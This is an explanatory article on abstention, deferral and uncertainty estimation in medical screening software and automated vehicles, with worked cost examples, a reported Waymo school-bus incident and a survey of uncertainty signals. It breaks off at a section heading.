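# Uncertainty and Abstention as a Safety Measure in Medical AI and Automated Driving

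## What does it mean for a medical or driving AI to abstain?

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer, or takes no normal action, on a case that is too uncertain for it to handle. The idea is older than today's machine learning. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers with a reject option. Companies now build abstention into medical software and automated vehicles because a wrong answer can injure someone, and a person or a better measurement may do better on the hard cases. A patient can usually come back for another photograph, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every second that the system remains undecided, and even a stopped car may block other road users.

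### An unreadable eye and a stopped car

EyeArt, a program from the company Eyenuk, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. The operator takes two photographs of each eye. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared version 2.2.0, and its summary gives the possible results for each eye as "negative, positive, or ungradable". If the photographs are too poor to analyse or a required view is missing, the operator gets feedback on image quality and can try again, after widening the pupil with drops if necessary.

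Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* for LumineticsCore, a similar program formerly named IDx-DR, require clinics to immediately re-test or refer every patient who gets no result. They also warn that a patient who gets no result even with dilated pupils may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye-care provider. The missing result is itself a clinical clue, since a cataract can spoil the photograph as well as impair the patient's sight.

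The driving case comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus loading pupils on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped and sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

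Both systems abstained. The program withheld a finding about the eye, and the car suspended normal driving while a question was unresolved. Texas law requires any driver who meets a loading school bus to stop, so stopping was briefly both the cautious and the correct action. Deferral is narrower than abstention because a named person or a second system must decide the case instead. An "ungradable" result becomes a deferral only when an eye specialist takes the patient on. If the clinic sends the patient home without an appointment, the software has abstained but nobody has decided the case. Escalation means sending the case or question to someone with more authority or information, with a time limit for the reply. The car's prompt was an escalation, and so is a referral letter with a date on it.

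Refusal on policy grounds differs from abstention, though the two can look the same from the outside. A chatbot that declines to give the lethal dose of a drug may well have the right figure, but its developer has decided that it should not disclose it. More evidence about the case would not change that outcome, whereas a system that abstains because a photograph is blurred gives a result when it receives a sharper one. Limits on where a system may operate resemble refusal because they are fixed rules that apply however clear the individual case is. But they are usually set for reasons of reliability, which makes them closer to abstention.

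### Handing over and stopping on the road

A car that abstains must still control its speed and position, and the driving industry has terms for this that medicine lacks. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, including steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the name for Levels 3 to 5 of its 0-to-5 scale. At Level 2 and below, a human driver supervises and does part of the driving. Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is designed to function in. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

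Levels 3 and 4 differ in who responds when the ADS meets a situation it cannot handle. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat does not have to watch the road while the ADS drives, but must respond when it issues a request to intervene. The ADS can therefore defer to that person, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time to respond. For example, a traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene issues the request, and the person steers around the wreck. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, so the ADS needs somewhere safe to stop. It performs the fallback itself and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

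The vocabulary is shifting a little. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The UN term is "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the tables.

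SAE International allows an automated vehicle to stop in its current path as well as to move out of traffic. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that the definition of a safe stop should set a minimum level of safety. It would arguably class a system as Level 3 if a vehicle waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. This is a good objection, because a Level 4 label implies that the vehicle can reach safety without help, and a car that blocks a junction until somebody answers has not done so.

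SAE International names two triggers for fallback: a failure that stops the system from driving reliably, and an exit from the ODD. Applying these triggers still takes judgement. For example, SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of faded paint, the feature keeps driving by using other sensors, a digital map and the vehicle in front. It issues a request to intervene only if the lines stay hidden for longer. Neither trigger covers doubt about a single object on a clear, dry morning, which was the situation in Austin.

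Remote assistance covers this gap by having a person elsewhere give information or advice when a driverless vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The ADS does all the driving throughout. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) also describes the car as staying in control while it evaluates the input, and as free to stop if that is safest. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the system can "use or reject" the advice. By these descriptions, the Austin prompt was an escalation without deferral, but it is hard to say that the agent decided nothing, because the car had sent a yes-or-no question and moved off after the answer.

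Waymo also states that its agents respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them continuously. The arrangement therefore depends on an uncertainty signal, a number computed at run time that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. If a car misreads a scene and the signal stays low, the car will not request help.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Selective prediction is the technical name for a predictor that answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) sets it out with two functions. The predictor f produces an answer for an input x. The selector g gives 1 for "accept" or 0 for "abstain", typically by comparing a confidence number with a threshold. The system's output is f(x) when g(x) = 1, and "abstain" otherwise. Two quantities then describe its performance:

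- Coverage = E[g(X)], the expected share of cases that the system handles itself.
- Selective risk = E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)], the expected loss on those cases alone.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the error rate among accepted cases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls these errors "silent" failures. The system did not abstain, so the clinician receives the wrong answer without warning.

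A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

The ten cases below are invented. The system accepts a case when its confidence is at or above the threshold.

| Case | Confidence | Answer | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | accept | accept |
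| 2 | 0.98 | right | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.96 | wrong | accept | accept |
| 4 | 0.94 | right | accept | accept |
| 5 | 0.93 | right | accept | accept |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | accept | abstain |
| 7 | 0.80 | wrong | accept | abstain |
| 8 | 0.75 | right | accept | abstain |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | abstain | abstain |
| 10 | 0.50 | right | abstain | abstain |

At a threshold of 0.70 the system handles eight cases out of ten, so coverage is 80%. Two of the eight answers are wrong, which gives a selective risk of 25%. The average confidence on the eight is 90% while only 75% are right, so the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points. (A proper check of calibration compares confidence with accuracy separately at each level of confidence, and ten cases are too few for that.)

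Raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts coverage to 50% and selective risk to 20%. The system's average confidence in the cases it still answers is 96%, but only 80% of those answers are right. The stricter threshold passes three more cases to someone else, two that the system had right and one that it had wrong. Case 3, the remaining error, is accepted at both thresholds. Only a threshold above 0.96 would stop it, and the system would then answer just two of the ten cases.

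Calibration and the ability to pick out errors are separate properties, though people often confuse them. If the system had stated 0.70 confidence on all ten cases, it would be perfectly calibrated here, because seven of the ten answers are right. It would still be useless for abstention, because no threshold could separate one case from another. Conversely, halving every confidence number and both thresholds would let the same cases pass and leave coverage and selective risk unchanged, but the stated confidence would no longer represent the probability that an answer is right.

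### Ambiguous evidence and missing knowledge

A case can be uncertain because the evidence is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as randomness in the process that generates the data, such as noisy labels or overlapping classes. More training examples of the same kind do not remove it, but a new measurement may. For example, when a chest X-ray is compatible with both pneumonia and heart failure, a blood test can help distinguish them.

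Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little information about the process that generates the data, so it should shrink as training data accumulate. A program whose training set included only four photographs of a rare eye disease would have this kind of uncertainty about a new case, even if the new photograph were sharp.

What should follow an abstention depends on whether the cause is ambiguity or ignorance. An ambiguous case needs another look, so a clinic should retake the image or run a further test, and a car may need to slow down until the object is closer. When the cause is ignorance, the case should go to someone who knows, because a second sharp photograph of the same unfamiliar eye won't help the program.

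The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance, although anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The type of uncertainty therefore depends on the model used. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers have used the two terms for many more than two concepts, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes recent doubts about whether the two can be cleanly separated in large models. The distinction is a good guide to what would help in a given case, but a weaker basis for trusting that a system's separate scores for the two types measure what their labels imply.

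### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which developers trained and tested the system. It is easy to confuse with an input from outside the system's operational design domain (ODD). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show the difference. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the model may still not have learned it. Training settings that give the best overall score can also leave the model poor at recognising a particular sign. These gaps are most dangerous when they are hidden, as they can be when location, speed and weather are all within limits but the sign ahead is new to the model.

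An input that belongs to none of a classifier's classes can still receive high confidence. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each class, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total so the results add up to 100%. Suppose a detector has three classes of sign and no "none of these" option, and it produces raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 for a sign that belongs to none of the three. The percentages are 99.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The 99.1% only compares the first class with the other two and does not measure how familiar the sign is.

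In the simplest two-class model, the raw score grows in proportion to an input's distance from the boundary between the classes. A score of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence, a score of 4 to 98%, and a score of 8 to 99.97%. An input far from the boundary, in a region where the developers had no examples, may therefore get the highest confidence. Good calibration on the test set does not prevent this, because the test set had no examples from that region either.

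### Several kinds of input

A multimodal system combines different kinds of input. For example, the model in the study by Jabbour and colleagues estimates the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from a chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs and demographic data. EyeArt is not multimodal, because all its photographs are of the same kind. Automated cars usually combine input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and often use a digital map as well.

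Combining inputs works differently in driving and medicine. A car's sensors observe the same scene at nearly the same moment, so their readings can conflict about a single object, as when the radar picks up an echo where the camera image shows open road. Medical inputs describe different aspects of a patient and arrive hours or days apart, and some never arrive. Jabbour and colleagues' sample case, for example, has no value for BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

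A system that gives several outputs may abstain on only part of a case. Jabbour and colleagues had their system show its estimate for some diagnoses and the message "the model defers to you" for others. They chose to withhold 28 of 135 predictions, which affected 23 of the 45 patients. Coverage is therefore 79% when counted by prediction, but only 49% of patients get a complete set. The choice of unit is even more open in driving. A car that stops once on every trip to send a question has very high coverage when measured by the minute, but zero coverage when measured by the trip.

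## When is abstaining safer than acting?

Abstaining is safer than acting when the system's own answer is expected to do more harm than whatever happens instead. In a clinic, the alternative is usually a referral, which takes a specialist's time and may also end in a mistake. On a road, it may be stopping in a dangerous place. The basic calculation is more than fifty years old, and much of the later work accounts for consequences it leaves out.

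### Chow's rule

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may reject a case instead of labelling it. Suppose a screening program is about to report that a patient has no disease. Let p be the probability that the report is wrong, C_err the cost of missing the disease, and C_ref the cost of a referral, all in the same unit. A correct report costs nothing, and for now the specialist never errs. The report then has an expected cost of p × C_err, while the referral costs C_ref whatever the patient has. The program should abstain when

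p × C_err > C_ref, or p > C_ref / C_err.

If a missed disease counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 2, the program should refer the patient when the risk of error is above 2%. Issuing a report has an expected loss of 1 at a 1% risk, which is better than referring, but an expected loss of 5 at a 5% risk, which is worse.

A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed disease, so positive reports need a separate threshold. If a false alarm costs 10 and a referral costs 2, the program can report disease when its chance of being wrong is below 2/10, or 20%. It therefore reports "no disease" when the probability of disease is under 2%, reports "disease" when it is over 80%, and refers everyone in between. As the cost of a referral rises, this middle range narrows and eventually disappears. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, shows that with two classes and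 a cost of 1 for every error, a referral must cost less than 0.5, the average cost of guessing at random.

The program does not need an exact probability to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the cut-off for a positive answer is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of the cut-off leads to the wrong decision. A program that estimates a 1% risk when the true risk is 4% will keep cases it should refer, and the survey warns against applying Chow's rule directly to confidence scores estimated from data. A developer can avoid this problem by trying several thresholds on held-out cases and keeping the one with the lowest measured cost.

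### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Specialists make mistakes too. If the person who receives the case errs at rate q, a referral has an expected cost of C_ref + q × C_err. The program should then abstain only when

p > C_ref / C_err + q.

With the same costs, the threshold is 2% plus q. If q is 10%, the program should keep every case with an error risk of up to 12%. For a case with a risk of 8%, four times the original threshold, the program's report has an expected cost of 8 and the referral an expected cost of 12.

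The relevant q is the reviewer's error rate on cases like the one at hand, not a general average, because cases that are hard for the software may also be hard for the doctor. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows an illness well or can run extra tests, the model should refer more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

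Madras and colleagues call this approach learning to defer. The developer trains the model on both the correct answers and examples of the reviewer's decisions, so that it learns whether it or the reviewer is likely to do better on each case. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the older approach, with a fixed penalty for each rejection, when the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer exactly when the model is at least as likely as the expert to be wrong. The paper also allows for a penalty on each query, and setting it to 2% of the penalty for an error gives the "2% plus q" rule above.

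Knowing the expert's strengths can change what the model should learn. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients and a model that can only separate sick from healthy patients with a straight line. No straight line works for the larger group, but the expert classifies everyone in it correctly. Trained alone to fit both groups, the model fits neither. It can leave the larger group to the expert and do well on the smaller one if it is trained together with the deferral rule. But the model is then fitted to a particular expert, and a doctor with different weaknesses may need a different rule.

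### The loss of the whole system

Selective risk counts only the errors among accepted cases, so it cannot show whether abstention has made patients safer. The loss on referred cases has to go into the same sum. Mozannar and Sontag write the system's loss as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the expert's loss on the rest. With delay as a separate term, the expected loss per case is

coverage × selective risk × C_err + (1 − coverage) × (C_ref + q × C_err + D),

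where D is the average harm that a referred patient suffers by waiting.

In this invented example, a clinic screens 1,000 patients, its reviewers err on 10% of referred cases, and the costs are the same as before. Waiting costs 1 per patient when the clinic refers 100 patients and 3 per patient when it refers 400, because the queue is longer.

| | Refer nobody | Refer 100 | Refer 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
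| Selective risk | 5.7% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Errors by the system | 57 | 27 | 6 |
| Errors by reviewers | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Cost of all errors | 5,700 | 3,700 | 4,600 |
| Cost of referrals | 0 | 200 | 800 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Total loss | 5,700 | 4,000 | 6,600 |

The strictest policy has the lowest selective risk but the greatest total loss, even greater than if the system never abstained, because it refers 300 extra patients. The system would have made 21 errors on these patients, while the reviewers make 30. The system should have kept these cases because its 7% error rate on them was well below the 12% threshold.

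The result depends on how often the reviewers err. If they never erred, the strictest policy would be best, with a total of 2,600 compared with 3,000 for the middle policy. A developer who assumes perfect reviewers will therefore tend to set the threshold too strictly. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in businesses, makes the related point that an abstention rate alone cannot show whether a deployment is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

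Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested abstention on 15 public datasets, including hospital readmissions and truck breakdowns. They set the cost of a missed case at 10 and of a false alarm at 1. The method that abstained most had an average cost of 0.021 per case, against 0.340 for a tuned rule that never abstained. But it sent 71.9% of cases to a person, so its cost stays that low only if reviews cost almost nothing. At 0.5 per review, those referrals would add 0.36 per case, more than the entire cost of the rule that never abstained.

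When Singh and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.5, the average cost was 0.313. The saving is hard to judge because they report the cost of the rule without abstention as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another. Under their standard settings, deferral reduced the average cost only when reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases.

Delay grows faster than the number of referrals. In the simplest queueing model, with cases arriving at random, a specialist who can review ten cases an hour takes an average of 15 minutes from referral to decision when six arrive each hour, and an hour when nine do. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), on content moderation, therefore proposes a rule that weighs the expected loss from relying on the AI against the congestion that one more case would cause. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the penalty for deferral as dependent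 on the state of the queue. Under such a rule, the same patient might go to a specialist on a quiet morning and get the program's answer on a busy afternoon. That may minimise total harm, but a hospital would have to decide whether it is fair.

Heavy referral can also raise q. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI-generated drafts. When risky drafts become more common, the growing backlog makes the reviewer's attention scarcer, and the reviewer passes more intermediate-risk drafts without checking them. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason to measure q at the referral volume the clinic expects rather than in a pilot with few referrals.

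Abstaining may also harm patients whom the system never assessed. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the FDA, calculated that software which moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) notes that such work had mostly neglected patients with other urgent conditions, who may wait longer when flagged scans move ahead of theirs. Referrals from an abstaining system can also delay these patients if they go to the same radiologists.

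### The signal must rank errors correctly

All of this assumes that the uncertainty signal is higher for wrong outputs than for right ones. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the confidence threshold never lowers the accuracy of the accepted cases if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the system is right more often than it is above the band.

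Accuracy above a confidence threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy in the band just above it and the accuracy higher up, so raising the threshold past that band lowers accuracy if the band is the more accurate of the two. For example, suppose a system is right on 72 of 80 cases with confidence above 0.9 (90%) and on 19 of 20 cases between 0.8 and 0.9 (95%). With the threshold at 0.8, it is right on 91% of accepted cases. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces this to 90%.

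Doku checked the condition on records of 10,000 hospital stays, using a model that assigns each stay to a care pathway. The condition held, with accuracy rising from 23% to 36%, 65%, 86% and 94% across five zones of increasing confidence. It failed on film ratings when the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones. The confidence score there measured how much past data existed for the viewer and the film. The typical error was 1.027 rating points with every prediction kept. Dropping the least confident 10% reduced it to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035.

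Viewers' tastes had changed, and even plenty of old data could not reveal that. Resetting the threshold on recent ratings did not help, because the cases were also ranked in the wrong order. Doku acknowledges that this one dataset supplies most of the evidence of failure, and film ratings are very different from medical data. Still, a hospital that replaces its scanners could have the same problem if its software treats familiar types of scan as safe, and testing for inversions on old cases would not reveal it.

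*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that recalibrating a finished model seldom fixes a bad ranking either. Recalibration does help a developer who wants to set the threshold at a stated risk, such as 12%.

An abstention signal can be useful even when the model would have answered most of the referred cases correctly. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one method made language models abstain on 12.3% of questions, and the ordinary model had erred on only 31.3% of those. Abstaining on the rest gave up correct answers, which the paper counts as "lost value". With the costs used here, the referrals would still be worthwhile, because a 31% error rate is far above the 12% threshold.

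However, good ranking is not enough. In the clinic example, the system ranks its groups of patients correctly, but the strictest threshold still does the most harm. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the ideal signal would rank cases by how much more likely the system is to err than the person who would take over. A signal based only on the system's errors will keep sending doctors the melanomas they are worst at recognising.

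### Driving on, slowing down or stopping

A driverless car often has nobody to take over in time, so the main drawback of abstaining is the danger of the car's own fallback rather than the burden of a referral. That danger depends on the car's location and the speed of the surrounding traffic. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, while a stop on a quiet street mostly causes inconvenience.

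Chow's rule compares two actions, but a car has at least three: keeping its speed, slowing down and stopping. Suppose it detects something ahead that has a 2% chance of being a solid obstacle, and it still has room to stop. The harm scores in this example are also invented. On the motorway, hitting the obstacle scores 1,000 at full speed and 200 after slowing down. The risk from following traffic adds 3 if the car slows and 30 if it stops. On the quiet street, the same four scores are 300, 50, 0.5 and 1.

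| Expected harm | Drive on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 20 | 7 | 30 |
| Quiet street | 6 | 1.5 | 1 |

If the only choices on the motorway were driving on and stopping, the car should drive on at full speed despite a 2% chance of a serious collision. Slowing down is much better than either. On these figures, it is the best action for any probability between about 0.4% and 13.5%, and stopping is best above that. On the street, stopping becomes best at 1%. A single confidence threshold for both roads would therefore be wrong on at least one of them.

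Slowing down also gives the car more time to gather evidence, an advantage the table omits. A car 70 metres from an object reaches it in about 5 seconds at 50 km/h and about 10 seconds at 25 km/h. As the car approaches, its sensors get a closer view, and the probability may move towards 0 or 1. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, so the car can get nearer before deciding whether to stop. Slowing down does not help when the slower car is itself the main hazard, as it may be just beyond a blind bend.

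Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, simulated a related problem and treated abstention as a "waiting state". Cars received radio reports of hazards ahead, some of them false, and had to decide whether to change route. Among encounters in which a car had received at least one report, allowing it to postpone a weak decision cut the share that ended in a wrong firm decision from 7.2% to 4.7%. But the car must eventually do something, and the results depended on what the undecided cars did when they reached the hazard:

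| Per 1,000 encounters | Hazards missed | Unnecessary detours |
|---|---|---|
| Always decide at once | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Wait, then keep the route if still unsure | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Wait, then follow the best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Wait, then assume the hazard is real | 84.5 | 123.2 |

Cars that waited and then kept their route if still unsure made no more wrong firm decisions than cars under the other two waiting policies, but they missed 36.8 more hazards than cars that decided at once. Waiting and then following the best guess improved the results in both columns. The extra evidence helped, and the average car decided only about one metre later. The study covers detours, not emergency braking, which leaves much less time to wait.

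### Abstention among other risk controls

Besides abstaining or answering, a third option is to make fewer cases uncertain. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, ranks the ways to control risk. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. If that is impossible, it should add protective measures, such as covers, barriers and alarms. Information for users, including warnings and training, comes last.

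Abstention usually belongs in the second group. A retinal program that withholds a finding from a blurred photograph lowers the chance that a wrong finding reaches the patient, though it does not prevent the blur. A camera that refocuses until the picture is sharp acts earlier and belongs with safer design. If the program shows the finding with a "low confidence" note, protection depends on somebody reading the note and acting on it, so the measure is closer to information for users.

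BSI adds that manufacturers must verify that a measure works and check that it introduces no new risks. For abstention, the new risks include the queue of cases waiting for human review and the effect on the people who take over. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. Manufacturers therefore need to test for these risks as well as whether the software abstains on the right images.

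ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying the standard to machine learning but excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the guidance adds no new process and does not expand the standard's requirements, so the ranking still applies.

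### Does abstention excuse a weak model?

A developer can make almost any model look accurate by letting it answer only the easiest cases. Doku's hospital model assigned the right pathway to 34.8% of patients overall. At the strictest threshold, it was right 98.6% of the time but handled only 0.9% of patients, so the hospital would still have to review about 99 in every 100.

The objection is sound when the developer reports only selective accuracy, but it is weaker when abstention is judged by total loss. Suppose a weak model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 patients and has a perfect uncertainty signal, so it refers only those 200. If reviewers err on 10% of them, the total loss under the earlier costs is 2,400 before counting any delay. A stronger model that is wrong on 50 patients but never abstains has a loss of 5,000. The weaker model is safer because all its errors are referred to reviewers.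 If the stronger model had the same perfect signal, its loss would be 600.

Real abstention signals are far from perfect, and the model's quality limits what they can achieve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* finds that limited model capacity can account for much of the gap between actual and ideal abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) treats answering questions and telling right answers from wrong ones as separate abilities. In a comparison where both systems answered 72.7% of the trivia questions, a better abstention method matched a specially trained model at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the trained model made fewer errors because it knew more of the answers.

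The ranking in ISO 14971 also discourages manufacturers from using abstention as an excuse for a weak model, since they should look for a safer design before adding protective measures. But the standard does not require them to further reduce a risk that is already acceptable. EU device law is stricter. According to the consultancy NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible. A company whose software abstains on most patients could therefore have to explain why it did not build a better model, even if the few answers the software gives are almost always right.

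## What signals can tell a multimodal system that it may be wrong?

A system cannot measure its own error at run time because nobody knows the right answer yet. Developers instead use signals such as the system's output probabilities, the spread of several answers, or the distance between a new case and old ones. Every signal misses some kinds of error, so the choice of signal determines which mistakes a clinic or a car can catch.

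### Predictive entropy and ensemble disagreement

Predictive entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K,

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives the usual rule, which is to predict when the entropy is at or below a threshold and otherwise defer to a clinician. This takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces the probabilities. But the rule misses any error made with high confidence. The unfamiliar road sign that a detector classified with 99.1% confidence has an entropy of 0.06, while the maximum for three classes is 1.10.

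A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers can average the entropy of these probabilities over all the tokens in an answer. This average mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that splits its probability between "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly" gets a higher entropy, although the two terms mean the same thing.

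An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately for the same task. For M members answering a yes-or-no question, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) splits the entropy of their average prediction, p̄, into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + D.

The sum on the right is the members' average uncertainty, and D is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between them. Suppose two members both give pneumonia a probability of 50%. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.69 and D is 0, which suggests ambiguous evidence. If one member gives 99% and the other 1%, the average and its entropy stay the same, but D rises to 0.64. The members have learned rules that give different answers for this patient, which can happen where training data are scarce.

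A five-member ensemble needs about five times the computation of a single model. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that running the members in parallel saves time but not total computation or storage. It also warns that when members are highly correlated, the estimated uncertainty is low even if they are all wrong. The method does not compare new cases with the training data, so members that learned the same shortcut may agree on a kind of input that none of them was trained on.

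Developers can also train a second model to combine an ensemble's average confidence with the disagreement among its members. *DEGRE* (Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on both to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The network replaces a fixed threshold on average confidence, but it cannot detect errors that the members confidently agree on.

### Distance from the training data

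Distance measures address unfamiliar inputs directly. A network's next-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, z, called its features. The method that *ReMaD* (2026) describes computes the average features μ_c of the training cases in each class, and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread around those averages. The score for a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

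d² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where training cases vary little. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 3 units from the centre in the first feature scores 2.25, while an image 3 units away in the second scores 36.

After one pass through the training data, the system only has to compare each new image with the class centres. A nearest-neighbour version compares it with individual training cases instead, which requires a lot of computation for large datasets.

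Distance from the training data does not reveal errors on familiar-looking cases. An X-ray that fits both pneumonia and heart failure may lie close to hundreds of training images. Distance can also fail to identify unfamiliar inputs, because a network trained to separate known classes may discard the detail that makes a new image unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this flaw is built in, because the method tests whether an input's features are atypical rather than whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. Only a few features are useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, and developers usually cannot tell which without examples of those inputs.

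The formula also assumes that features cluster regularly. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that feature vectors vary strongly in length, both within and between classes, which distorts the distance. It proposes normalising the features first.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times. They grouped two answers together if each implied the other, then computed the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, a group's probability is its share of the answers.

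One of their questions is about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If seven of ten answers name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61, however the model phrases them. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.27 here.

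The method takes a lot of computation because it generates several complete answers and compares the meaning of every pair in both directions. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and ten answers already require 90 checks across 45 pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reduce the number of answers needed. Long texts require more steps. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. A radiology report would need similar steps.

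The grouping can also fail. The method wrongly flagged an answer about the launch of a television service because some samples gave the full date and others only the year. In medicine, treating answers as different because one is more detailed might be right for a dose but wrong for a date of birth.

Semantic entropy's main weakness is that it misses consistent errors. If the training data contain a common misconception, the model may repeat it ten times and score 0. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) identifies a related weakness in long answers. Once a false claim is in the text, the model builds on it, and semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run. A reader who checks only the flagged sentences could therefore correct the first false claim and miss those that build on it.

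### Stated confidence and hidden states

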